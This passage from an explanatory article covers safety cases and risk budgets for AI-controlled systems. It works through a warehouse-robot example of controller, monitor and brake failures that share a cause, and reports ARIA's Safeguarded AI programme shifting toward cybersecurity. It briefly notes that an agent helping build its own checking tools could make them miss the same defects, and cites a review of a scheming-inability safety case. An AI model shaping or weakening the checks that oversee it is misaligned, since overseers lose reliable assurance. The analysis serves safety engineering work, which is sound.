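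RobotCorp makes a similar assumption in its case for code review, where no two of the required properties may share a failure mode. The company lists this as an open problem of high severity. It has not yet gathered evidence on whether its checking tools miss the same defects, and it warns that they might if the agent helped to build the tools. The case also lacks a derivation of the 1 in 10,000 target and an assessment of confidence in the main claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found comparable gaps in a real case, where Google DeepMind did not quantify the remaining risks or analyse how much confidence its claims needed.

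### A risk budget of 0.0001

A small example shows how dependence affects a risk budget. Suppose a warehouse robot's controller plans a dangerous move in 1% of runs, its monitor is faulty in 0.5%, and its emergency brake is faulty in 0.4%. Someone gets hurt if the controller plans a dangerous move and either the monitor or the brake is faulty. The budget allows this in at most 0.01% of runs.

If the three failures are independent, the risk is

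0.01 × (1 − 0.995 × 0.996) ≈ 0.00009,

which is within the limit. If their dependence is unknown, the Fréchet bound is the smaller of 0.01 and 0.005 + 0.004, or 0.009. This is 90 times the limit.

Now suppose the modules share an unknown: dust, which obscures the camera and makes the floor slippery. Failures occur only on dusty runs, which made up 10% of the tests. On those runs, the failure rates are 10% for the controller, 5% for the monitor and 4% for the brake, and the failures are independent of each other. The risk on a dusty run is then

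0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.96) = 0.0088.

| What the designer knows | Risk bound per run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 0.00009 | Yes |
| Nothing about dependence | 0.009 | No |
| Dust causes the failures, but its frequency is unknown | 0.0088 | No |
| Dust causes the failures and affects at most 10% of runs | 0.00088 | No |
| Dust causes the failures and affects at most 1% of runs | 0.000088 | Yes |

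When 10% of runs are dusty, each module fails as often overall as in the independent case, but the system's risk is about ten times higher. A designer who discovers this shared cause can try to control it. If better cleaning limits dust to 1% of runs, the system meets its risk budget.

The designer could realistically collect the evidence for this. By the first section's 5% cut-off, 300 inspections that found no dust would support the 1% figure. The designer doesn't have to assume that failures are independent on dusty runs. If the monitor and brake both worked in 33 recorded cases of a dangerous plan on a dusty run, the same cut-off limits their combined failure rate in such cases to 8.8%. Supporting the 0.0001 figure directly would take about 30,000 harmless runs.

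A 5% cut-off leaves too much doubt for a limit of 0.0001, but a stricter one needs surprisingly little data. With a cut-off of one in a million, the designer needs about 1,375 clean inspections and 150 recorded cases. Together with a similar test of the controller's failure rate on dusty runs, this adds at most 0.000003 to the risk bound, and the bound stays within the limit. A stricter cut-off doesn't help establish whether the test runs represent the warehouse where the robot will work, which is a harder problem.

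### Design choices that help

| Choice | Problem it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Certify whole policies | A stop rule that halts the system on every reading | A system that keeps to its policy after an alarm |
| Pass joint sets between modules | Intervals that omit how failure rates are linked | More information at each interface and more computation |
| Name shared unknowns | Modules that assume different values of the same unknown | Evidence that the unknown really is the same |
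| Learn how signals relate to harm | Dilation | Records of harmful runs, or good substitutes |
| State every dependence assumption | Low bounds that depend on unnoticed independence | Careful documentation and review |

Certifying whole policies is the easiest of these options for a software system, but it doesn't make any particular run safer. Learning what the signals mean can make a run safer, because the system can then stop when the risk is high, but this is the slowest option when harm is rare.

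The warehouse robot example shows what joint sets can contribute. With dust on 1% of runs, the overall failure rates are 0.1% for the controller, 0.05% for the monitor and 0.04% for the brake. From these figures alone, a designer gets a risk of 0.0000009 by assuming independence, which is about a hundred times too low, or 0.0009 by assuming nothing about dependence, which is about ten times too high. If each team instead reports its failure rates with and without dust, and all of them use the same name for dust, the designer gets the correct 0.000088.

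Joint sets and names help only with links that somebody has identified. If nobody has thought of dust, the teams will report the same three overall rates as before, and their product will look acceptable. Stating the independence assumption doesn't change the bound, but it shows a reviewer what to check. For this robot, the reviewer could check the records of controller failures to see how often the monitor or brake failed at the same time.

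### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has moved its demonstrations away from the physical systems where these problems are hardest. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers, but cancelled the selection in late 2025, close to the application deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities the gatekeeper needed would soon arrive anyway.

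ARIA moved the £18 million to its mathematical toolkit. It then dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity its main application area, with £22 million now funding eight projects. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, writes in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI risks, starting with secure software and hardware.

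Many proofs about software avoid dilation because they establish that a program behaves correctly on every permitted input, which leaves no probability interval to widen. Guarantees for separate parts can therefore be chained without loss. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Engineers could prove that such a firewall blocks every forbidden message without estimating how often attackers will send one. They would still need probabilities to bound the risk of a blackout, which also depends on hardware faults, stolen passwords and operators' mistakes.

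ARIA still funds work on the underlying theory, including Staton's project on categorical probability, Kosoy's on learning theory and Zanasi's on diagrams for probabilistic processes. Ammann still sees a certified controller, monitor and backup as a possible application once the tools mature. However, the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. The first-phase cyber-physical projects will run to completion, but the call that would have taken such work further is gone. ARIA may therefore finish with better methods for combining credal-set bounds but no large physical system on which to test them.
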